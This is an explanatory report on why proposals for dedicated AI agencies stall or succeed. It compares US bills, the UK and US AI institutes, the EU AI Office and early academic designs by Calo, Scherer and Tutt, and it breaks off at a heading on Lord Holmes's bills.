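# Why proposals for dedicated AI agencies stall or succeed

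## What a dedicated AI agency is and which ones have been proposed

A dedicated AI agency is a public body, or a named unit inside one, whose main job is artificial intelligence. Since 2017, legislators, governments, academics, campaigners and AI companies have proposed such bodies, ranging from an advisory committee to a cabinet department that could forbid a model's release. Few of these proposals have produced a body, though six of the sixteen in the table below did.

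Most existing AI bodies cannot order a company to do anything. The best known is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in early 2025. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), it served as the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. These institutes study and test AI models, largely by agreement with the companies that build them. In the United States, no federal bill to create an AI body that can give orders has become law.

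### Regulators, testing bodies and coordinating bodies

A regulator can bind companies through rules, orders, licences or fines. The EU AI Office is one such regulator, a unit of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and coding assistants are built on.

A testing body evaluates models and publishes or shares its findings, but a company may ignore findings it dislikes. The US institute, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is a testing body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its page lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The page also lists a task outside testing, which is to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"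 of American technology.

A coordinating body helps departments work together using the staff and authority they already have. NIST runs one, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which draws on the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

An agency's name doesn't reliably show what kind of body it is. An "office" may be a regulator and a "center" may have no authority at all, so the answer depends on the legal text. H.R. 9363, a bill now in Congress, is one example. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would put the US institute into law but states that the section "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It would also bar every level of American government from using what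 a company gives the institute to regulate that company's related activity.

### Statutes, orders and money

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. An executive order is a president's written instruction to government departments, which needs no vote and which the next president can cancel with another order. Ministers and cabinet secretaries can do something similar on a smaller scale by reorganising their own departments, and governments have created several AI bodies this way. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes CAISI as an entity that Lutnick created and that legislation would write into law.

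A codified body's existence and powers rest on a law, and only another law can remove them. That protects the body from a new minister, but the protection may be temporary. For example, the section of H.R. 9363 that establishes the institute would expire five years after enactment.

The US Congress funds agencies in two steps, which newspaper reports often confuse. An authorisation is a law that permits spending up to some level, and an appropriation is a later law that provides the money. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the US institute from fiscal 2027 to 2032, while Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An agency can therefore have a large authorisation but no money, or have money without a statute of its own, as the US institute does today.

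A veto point is a stage at which one actor can stop a proposal. A federal bill in the United States normally needs the approval of committees in both chambers, then both full chambers, then the president's signature, and a committee can stop it by not acting on it. Senator Michael Bennet's plan for a commission on digital platforms failed this way. *US SB1671* (2023), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, records one action on the 2023 version, its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Other systems have different veto points. The European Parliament can ask for an agency, but as a rule only the Commission can propose the law that would create it.

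### Six powers

A body's mandate is the tasks and legal authority it receives. The six powers that matter for judging a mandate are to demand information, compel testing, license or approve, block or withdraw a model, fine, and make binding rules. Drafters vary widely in how strong they make each power.

Two Senate bills differ in what information developers would have to provide and who would test their models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Energy Secretary request a developer's code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The department would offer the tests, some of them classified, and developers would have to take part. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney introduced with four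 colleagues, a new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation. The developer would run it before release and send in the results.

A licensing requirement is different from a power to block releases. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose final approval a developer would need before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a licensing requirement, because a model could not be released if officials did nothing. Under the Romney bill, the developer gives notice, and the office may then open a review, which it must finish within 90 days. The office can prohibit the release, but nothing in the text makes the developer wait for permission, so a model could be released if officials did nothing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of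 July 2026, uses the word "license" differently. The government would license the outside organisations that assess developers, and no model would need a licence, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The proposals also differ in how long a block could last. Romney's office could prohibit a release indefinitely, though only over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

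The bills differ on both fines and rule-making. Romney's text sets a maximum fine of $1 million a day, while the Hawley–Blumenthal text sets a minimum of $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of assessors, and what counts as a substantial change to a model. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary redefine which systems the law covers, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

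### Six marks of durability

Durability is how far a body keeps its existence, name, host department, leadership, budget and mission over time. A body can keep some of these and lose others. The US institute has existed since 2023 and has stayed at NIST, but it is on its third name, and its mission has changed along with its name. The UK institute kept its core work of evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, when the government renamed it. The OECD says the change broadened the institute's mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats.

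A statute would not settle all six marks either. H.R. 9363 secures the institute's existence for five years but changes its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It also invites the Commerce Secretary to study moving it out of NIST. The last line of the committee's text, which amends the table of contents of an older law, still uses the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

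Whether anyone created the agency is therefore too crude a test of success. A body with no powers, no secure budget and a mission that changes with the government would pass it. The test would also treat the FRONTIER Act and the Romney bill as equal if Congress passed both, although the Romney bill sets up its office in much more detail. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the existence of the Under Secretary who would run that law depends on a single line in the definitions section. The Romney bill sets a 180-day deadline for opening its office and provides for a Senate-confirmed head, staff on loan from other agencies and up to 50 hires outside the ordinary civil-service rules.

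The crude test also misclassifies some failures, because a sponsor can lose the vote and still achieve some of the bill's aims. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but saw it as a guide to how progressive Democrats were approaching AI before the midterms and the 2028 presidential race.

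### Sixteen proposals, 2017 to 2026

The table covers only proposals that reached an official text: a bill, a law, a government decision or a parliamentary vote. It excludes op-eds, think-tank reports and company blueprints. It also excludes discussion drafts, because they can change before they are introduced. In June 2026, for example, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. In the version the Washington Examiner described, CAISI would have licensed the outside assessors. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, that job had gone to the new Under Secretary. The table counts the proposal once, as the FRONTIER Act.

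The table includes only bodies whose main job is AI, which makes commissions for digital platforms borderline cases. It includes Bennet's because its sponsors amended the proposal in 2023 to cover algorithmically generated content and automated decisions, as Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) notes. It leaves out a rival commission from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham because LegiScan's *US SB2597* (2023) summarises its subjects as competition, transparency, privacy and national security on platforms. A reader could reasonably draw this line elsewhere. A bill reintroduced in a later Congress counts once, under its first year. Of the institutes modelled on the UK's, only the American one has a row.

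| Year | Place | Proposer | Form proposed | What happened | Powers proposed | Powers that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | EU | European Parliament | Agency for robotics and AI, to supply expertise | Commission did not propose it | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | US | Sen. Cantwell, Rep. Delaney (FUTURE of AI Act) | Advisory committee in the Commerce Department | Died in committee | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | UK | Government | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body | Opened in 2018; new name in 2024 | 0 | 0 |
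| 2021 | Spain | Government | Supervisory agency for AI | Operating | – | – |
| 2022 | Canada | Government (Bill C-27) | AI and Data Commissioner | Bill died in January 2025 | – | 0 |
| 2022 | US | Sen. Bennet | Digital platform commission | Died in committee | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | UK | Government | Testing institute | Operating under its second name | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | US | Biden administration | Testing institute at NIST | Operating under its third name | 0 | 0 |
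| 2024 | EU | European Commission | AI Office | Operating as a regulator | – | – |
| 2024 | California | State Sen. Wiener (SB 1047) | Board of Frontier Models | Governor vetoed the bill | – | 0 |
| 2024 | US | Sen. Romney and four others | AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department | Lapsed when that Congress ended | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | US | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | Evaluation programme in the Energy Department | In committee | 3 | 0 |
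| 2025 | New York | Legislature and governor (RAISE Act) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Governor signed the law | – | – |
| 2026 | US | Rep. Obernolte (H.R. 9363) | The US institute, put into law | House committee approved it | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | US | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and four others (FRONTIER Act) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | In committee | 5 | 0 |
| 2026 | US | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September | 5 | 0 |

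A power counts if the text gives it to the body, its head or the department that houses it. Compulsory outside audits count as testing, and fines count even if the Attorney General has to pursue them. Authority to change a single threshold does not count as rule-making. A dash marks a body that shares its powers with a minister, a commission or an attorney general under a wider law, because a number alone would be misleading.

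Some of the counts are firmer than others. The counts for Romney, Hawley–Blumenthal and H.R. 9363 come from the bills themselves, and the FRONTIER Act's comes from its sponsors' section-by-section account. The Sanders–Casar count depends on press reports and a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It misses six only because the penalties listed there are prison and a "corporate death penalty", not fines. Bennet's count of four comes from a short description by Akin Gump. Hawley and Blumenthal would also forbid the release of any model whose developer refuses to take part in testing, which comes close to a power to block. The table leaves this out because the department would have no discretion, and a developer that took part could release a model even if it did badly.

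American federal bills since 2022 that would create a new body each propose three to five powers. H.R. 9363, which would codify a small existing centre, proposes none, and it cleared its House committee unanimously. That one vote is weak evidence that bills without new powers do better, because codifying a centre is a much smaller step than creating a department, and Roll Call reported that the committee postponed the arguments over how much money the centre needs and how many experts it may hire.

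The table undercounts failures, especially British ones. A bill introduced in Congress leaves a public record even if it has no prospect of passing, but a British minister who considers an AI regulator and drops the idea usually leaves nothing an outsider can find. A comparison of success rates between the two countries would therefore largely reflect this difference in records. The table also misses proposals that were scaled back before they became bills. In 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that called for an independent body to license AI developers. It never became a bill, so it is not in the table, and in 2025 the two senators introduced a bill for a testing programme instead.

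Four of the federal bills in the table are still pending, but they will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

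## Arguing for a new body rather than existing regulators

Anyone who proposes an AI agency has to explain why existing regulators can't do the job. Three American lawyers wrote the first full explanations between 2014 and 2017, and they proposed three quite different agencies.

### Calo, Scherer and Tutt

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed the smallest of the three in Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). He began with Toyota drivers who alleged that their cars had accelerated on their own. Congress told the Transportation Department to look for an electronic cause, but the department's road-safety agency, NHTSA, lacked the expertise to analyze the software. It asked NASA for help, and NASA's engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo thought regulators couldn't keep relying on NASA once driverless cars and delivery drones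 became common. His commission would start with a handful of engineers and lawyers, who would direct money to basic research and advise other agencies, legislators and courts. It would write no rules, at least at first, and Calo thought general enforcement so early would be a mistake.

In 2016, Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Liability rules would give companies a reason to seek certification. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. If an uncertified system did, its makers, sellers and operators would be liable without proof of fault, and the victim could collect the full sum from any one of them. A company that wanted a certificate would hand over its source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. Scherer was trying to fix weaknesses in ordinary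 lawsuits. Judges see a case only after the harm has happened, they hear from experts hired by the two sides, and plaintiffs' lawyers pick cases by the likely payout, which may have little to do with where the danger is greatest.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) went furthest, proposing an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were and leave most of them alone. It could require approval before anyone sold or used the most opaque and dangerous ones. One of Tutt's sample standards would require evidence, with 95% statistical confidence, that a driverless car's software would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he took from American roads in 2012. Like Scherer, he doubted that lawsuits could keep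 up. When a learning algorithm causes harm, it may be hard to tell whether it malfunctioned, and harder to decide which of the people who wrote, trained, sold or used it should pay.

### Scarce expertise and duplication

All three lawyers argued that government knew too little about the technology and learned too slowly. Calo's best example was Nevada, which passed the first driverless-car law in 2011 but defined the cars so broadly that the law would have covered models already on sale with automatic crash avoidance. The state had to repeal the law and write a new definition. Tutt added that one national agency could attract better people than fifty states or ten agencies competing for them.

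The obvious objection to a new body is that it would duplicate existing ones. Calo conceded that NIST, the White House science office or the Congressional Research Service could hold the expertise he wanted. But he argued that scattering it among them would make less sense as robots grew more important, and that a standards agency would be an odd choice to advise the whole government. Washington later did roughly what he advised against when it put the US institute inside NIST. This has worked better than he expected in at least one respect, since NIST's taskforce on national-security risks has drawn in agencies from across the government.

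Scherer raised a harder problem with his own proposal. While a technology is young, the people who understand it best are the ones building it, and companies can outbid the government for them. An agency might also hire experts in one kind of AI just as the field moved to another. But existing regulators have the same trouble hiring, so this is more a reason to have modest expectations of any regulator than to oppose a new one.

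*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites bureaucratic precedents for doubting that Calo's proposed commission would only advise, as he intended. Calo's wording gives this doubt some support, because he ruled out rule-making only for the commission's "initial incarnation" and hoped it would be the start of an agency that could one day regulate in earnest.

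### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Calo called the existing approach "hopelessly piecemeal". Tutt pointed out that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and so face two sets of rules from two agencies that didn't share what they learned.

Opponents of a new body argue that AI's spread into every sector favors existing regulators, because a regulator that knows medicine or banking will judge an AI system in that field better than a generalist could. Christina Montgomery of IBM told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should regulate uses of AI in context and that existing authorities could already act in their own fields. The UK government had rejected a single AI regulator earlier that year on similar grounds. Senator Chris Coons answered Montgomery that existing American regulators were short of money and lacked many of the legal powers they needed,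 and she agreed, according to the U.S. Senate transcript.

The case for a new body is much stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. Suppose an employer buys software to rank job applicants, and it keeps passing over women. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal job discrimination law and can pursue the employer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that the FTC has explained how that authority covers AI. The FTC could therefore pursue a vendor that advertised biased software as fair.

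Neither agency checks the software before it goes on sale, as Tutt's proposed agency would. He borrowed a test from federal employment guidelines, under which a selection method generally counts as having an adverse impact if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The guidelines apply the test to an employer's results, but Tutt's sample standard would apply a version of it to the software, with 95% confidence.

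For the hiring tool, a new agency would mainly change the timing and move the burden of proof to the vendor, but it wouldn't necessarily be more willing to enforce the rules. Tutt relied on an argument that Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had made about consumer lending, where bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation, while the FTC had the motivation but not the authority. A version of the same problem has since arisen in employment law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement against practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, the kind of harm the 80% test detects. A new AI agency under the same president could receive the same instruction.

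One frontier model can rank job applicants, answer medical questions and look for flaws in other people's software. The employment commission could act if an employer used it to discriminate, the FDA if a company sold it as a medical device, and the FTC if its developer lied about it. These powers depend on a particular use or claim, so none of them applies just because a developer is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. No federal regulator has standing authority to make that developer test the model first or hold it back, and the US institute tests models only by agreement.

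The argument that a new body would fill gaps left by existing regulators is much stronger for a body confined to frontier models than for one that covers all algorithms. The AI Now Institute points out that a new agency needs a defined jurisdiction, and that existing agencies may have to hand over work or agree to share it. Dividing up that work would be a large job for an agency like Tutt's, which would have final say over every algorithm in any product. A frontier-model body would take over much less of other agencies' work.

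A Hoover Institution paper makes a similar split between uses and frontier development but is less encouraging. It argues that governments can regulate uses, but that no single country can limit what capabilities exist, because dozens of nations do the research, publish it and can buy the computing power. If so, the biggest gap in American law would also be the hardest to fill. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had partly answered this argument at the 2023 hearing, where he said he expected relatively few companies to reach the leading edge and saw some benefit in having so few to watch. An agency could supervise those companies without controlling what the rest of the world builds.

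### Approval before release

Tutt wanted Congress to require approval in advance without waiting for a disaster, and his argument rests mostly on the history of the FDA. In 1937 a Tennessee company mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress gave the FDA authority to review drugs before sale. Later, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around the world. The FDA had delayed its approval for a year, which kept most of the harm out of the United States, and Congress then tightened the rules on clinical trials.

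Tutt expected critics to call this premature, bad for innovation, or both. He answered that algorithms were improving so quickly that "too soon" might turn into "too late" with almost no time in between, and that some regulation was coming anyway, so the choice was between a planned system and a slow, reactive one. That didn't satisfy free-market critics. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* sets out a case against both licences and pre-market approval. Tutt's answer is also a little too simple, because a planned system, such as Scherer's, doesn't have to make every developer of a powerful model wait for permission.

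Tutt admitted the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. He thought dividing the authority would more likely lead to incoherence and inaction, and he noted that where two agencies share a field, a company has to capture both. The AI Now Institute has warned of a related problem, "check-box certification", in which approval becomes a formality and distracts from the enforcement that agencies can already do.

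Even without capturing the regulator, large firms could benefit from expensive licences, which keep smaller rivals out. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources, hinder useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. Tutt has no real answer to this beyond exempting most algorithms. Scherer has a partial answer. Under his scheme, a small company could sell its system without a certificate, but a single serious accident might then bankrupt it.

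### Whether licensing could work

The Stanford brief summarises a much longer article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), in which Guha, Lawrence and colleagues asked whether an agency could administer a licensing law, setting aside whether Congress would pass one.

The agency would first have to decide which models need a licence, and nobody has a good measure of which capabilities are dangerous. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what the law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, though it would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, and gave two off-the-cuff examples, manipulating people's beliefs and helping create new biological agents.

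The agency would then need a test to apply. Car regulators can run realistic crash tests because they know how people use cars. A general-purpose model has no settled use, and Guha and colleagues ask how an agency can write a standard for a technology that wasn't built for any particular task. Tutt's sample standards unintentionally illustrate the problem, since they cover driving, share trading and hiring, and each one works because the job is known.

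Developers also keep changing their models after release. An agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence, and the FDA's experience suggests that this is difficult even for narrow products. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, including 221 in 2023, up from 64 in 2018. It has begun letting manufacturers agree some updates with it in advance, but those plans don't cover a change in the hospital setting or the patients. Reviews could also be too slow. The median FDA review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

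Guha and colleagues doubt the idea of a single licensing body as much as they doubt the tests. Most licensing proposals put one body in charge, but it might struggle to use the knowledge built up by the agencies that already oversee medicine, cars or finance. Stanford HAI adds that writing criteria and setting up the agency would take months, if not years.

These are good objections to licensing AI in general, but they are weaker against a law that covers a short list of catastrophic risks. Officials can test for a specific danger without knowing every use of a model, and the US institute already evaluates models for cyber and chemical-weapons risks. The article's appendix is also out of date. It finds that ChatGPT and Wikipedia reveal much the same information about making a pandemic pathogen, but the models of 2026 are far more capable.

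An American agency would also face legal limits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. They add that drafters of a licensing law would have to plan for court review of the agency's decisions and for disputes over the extent of its authority.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

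Altman gave the idea its most prominent endorsement at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they ruled for a day, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety tests that models had to pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's and a monitoring agency that could recall products. Even Montgomery, who had come to defend existing regulators, said "Oh, absolutely" when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised agency. Senator Peter Welch said he had concluded that the country had to have one.

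Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time, and not for what models could do at the time. Guha and colleagues record that Microsoft's blueprint for AI regulation that year also called for licences for large models and for the data centres that host them.

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, and according to Fortune (2025) he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American companies down. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to the race with China. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed and warned against pre-approval requirements.

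Cruz's question invited that answer, so it doesn't prove that Altman had given up on regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought "some policy is good", but had become more afraid that it could go too far as he learned "more about how the world works". He made neither IBM's argument that existing regulators could do the work nor Stanford's that a licensing agency couldn't. His answer to Cruz was about computing power, data and foreign competitors. Schatz, a Democrat, said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style pre-approval either.

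In 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under the draft, outside evaluators of AI models would not need a government licence.

### Private evaluators as an alternative

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a more demanding proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a month before Altman's first hearing. They wanted the government to require AI companies to buy regulation from private firms. The government would set the required outcomes and oversee the private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Like Calo and Tutt, Hadfield and Clark started from the premise that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules. They also thought that industry self-regulation left companies unaccountable to the public.

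The scheme deals well with hiring, since private regulators could pay private-sector salaries. But a company would choose and pay its own regulator, and would have an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one. Guha and colleagues see the same danger in outside audits, and treat the auditors' independence as the main institutional problem. The government therefore has to decide which private regulators are good enough and drop the ones that aren't.

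Accredited private evaluators reduce the number of experts the government has to employ, but officials still have to supervise them. Using evaluators therefore doesn't settle whether a new public body is needed. The FRONTIER Act pairs the evaluators with a new body, although its earlier draft shows that an existing agency could license them instead.

### Whether the better arguments fared better

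Of the three early designs, Tutt's has the most thorough replies to critics, but nothing like it exists in the United States. Calo's modest advisory body is closest to what governments later built. The American and British institutes also collect technical expertise and cannot bind companies. Unlike Calo's proposed body, they test models, and nothing in his paper or theirs shows that anyone took the idea from him. Three papers are too few to separate the effect of how well a proposal was defended from the effect of how much power it sought, because Tutt's was the best defended and would also have given an agency the most power.

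Tutt's history suggests that argument has rarely been enough. The FDA gained its main powers after the drug deaths of 1937 and the thalidomide disaster. Bar-Gill and Warren made the case for a consumer finance agency, and Congress created one in 2010, after a financial crisis. Their argument was ready when the crisis came, and a good paper may not be able to do more than that for a proposed agency.

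The 2023 hearing is a further reason for doubt. A leading company, an independent scientist and several senators supported a new agency there, yet that year's Hawley–Blumenthal licensing plan later shrank to a testing programme. Nobody had shown in the meantime that existing regulators could stop the release of a dangerous model.

The arguments may have had more influence on what later sponsors asked for. Romney's 2024 bill covered only a few catastrophic risks, so it left hiring tools to the regulators that already handle them. The FRONTIER Act would draw on experts outside the government. Both choices are consistent with critics' earlier objections to a single agency for all of AI, though neither bill has become law.

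## Creating a body without a statute: the United Kingdom

A government that has accepted the case for an AI body can ask the legislature to create one or set it up itself. British ministers have set up theirs themselves, and one of these bodies, the AI Security Institute, has now operated under three prime ministers without a statute of its own.

### The executive route and its price

In Britain, the executive route needs little more than a minister's decision. The minister opens a unit inside a department, moves or hires people into it, and pays them from money Parliament has already voted for the department. The plan doesn't need a committee's approval, and the second chamber can't delay it.

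A minister can set up a unit quickly by organising the government's own staff, but a new duty on a private company needs an act of Parliament, or regulations made under one. A unit created this way therefore starts with none of the six powers unless an older law already provides them. The next minister can also undo the decision just as easily.

In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), the American political scientists William Howell and David Lewis measured one disadvantage of creating agencies without a statute. They studied 425 US federal agencies established between 1946 and 1995, and compared how far each one's design insulated it from the president, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms or placing it outside the cabinet departments. Agencies created by executive action were significantly less insulated than those Congress created by law. Howell and Lewis also found that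 the ease of passing laws in Congress helped to predict how many agencies the executive created, and concluded that gridlock gives presidents room to build agencies alone and on their own terms.

The study deals more with control than with survival, but the two are related because if one leader can shape a body alone, the next leader can too.

The finding on gridlock applies less well to Britain. American presidents often act alone because Congress won't act. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can pass most of the laws it wants, and Labour won a very large majority in July 2024. Parliamentary obstruction is therefore a poor explanation if such a government leaves an AI body without a statute.

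### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation opened in 2018, inside the department then responsible for digital policy. It advised ministers on how to govern data and AI, and published reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithmic decisions. When the government consulted on the centre's design that year, it said it planned to establish the centre in law, which would have given it some independence from the ministers it advised.

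The government never put the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on a statutory footing. In 2023 it disbanded the centre's advisory board, and in February 2024 it renamed what was left the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name reflected a different job, helping organisations adopt AI. Parliament did not vote on these changes because it had never voted on the centre itself.

A statute would have made the centre harder to absorb into its department, but it might not have saved the centre's work. A body that only gives advice has few defenders whatever its legal basis, and a minister can ignore a statutory adviser too.

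### From a white paper to an institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that ruled out a new AI regulator. It set five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields (summarised in Professional Security's *MPs on AI*). The government thought a new cross-sector regulator would add confusion and conflict with existing regulators' work. It also put off giving regulators a legal duty to consider the principles. Three years later at least 13 regulators had remits that touched on AI and none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

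Within weeks, the same government was building another kind of AI body. It announced a taskforce on foundation models in April and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, which took over from the taskforce. Between April and September, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the three men saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. In an evidence session published by UK Parliament, the chair of a House of Lords committee found the "continual name changes" curious.

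Britain opened a testing body about seven months after rejecting a regulator. The two decisions were consistent because the institute did not regulate anyone. It relied on a commitment leading companies made at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release.

According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns before the 2024 election about Politico reports that some developers had not given the institute their models for testing before release. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, supported using existing regulators but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if those regulators lacked the powers they needed.

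### The renaming of February 2025

Sunak lost the election in July 2024, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute. Seven months later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the chair of the science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

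When Sunak's government launched the institute, it promised to examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a loss of human control over AI. Kyle's letter said the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other parts of his department would handle. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. He kept loss of control in its remit, citing the risk that harm might come "from the models themselves". The new mandate, which the OECD describes as broader, was broader on crime but narrower on social harms.

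Ministers since Kyle have described the new name mostly as a matter of emphasis. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in a February session of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI increasingly had national-security implications, and that the name probably also helped attract certain kinds of talent. He said his information was second-hand, since the decision was made before his time. Whatever the reason for the name, a minister had changed a public body's mission through a speech and a letter.

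### The promises to legislate

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes this promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* to argue that the party should now keep it.

Ministers made a second promise in January 2025, when the government replied to the science committee's report on AI governance. The government agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. It also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

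The binding rules would have applied to the companies. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it would have protected the institute against changes by a later minister without giving it any of the six powers.

The consultation was repeatedly delayed. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, one witness told the human rights committee that it had reportedly moved into the new year. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected a law that narrow to do little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

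By July 2025 ministers had stopped repeating the second promise. In reply to a parliamentary question about whether the secretary of state planned to give the institute statutory powers, the junior minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), didn't mention the institute.

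Narayan was more direct in February 2026, when Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, asked him whether there was a plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. He said that the institute's access to models before release was unparalleled in the world and that he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", but he promised to keep the question under review.

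That argument is serious, because a law might add little except friction if companies already hand over their models. But it depends on the companies continuing to do so, and it covers only access. Onwurah also asked whether the government had finished the analysis of regulatory gaps that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen any single exercise that looked for gaps across AI. He pointed to one gap that ministers had found and were taking powers to close, which concerned chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act. The government was therefore relying on existing regulators without an overall review of the gaps.

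### Lord Holmes's bills

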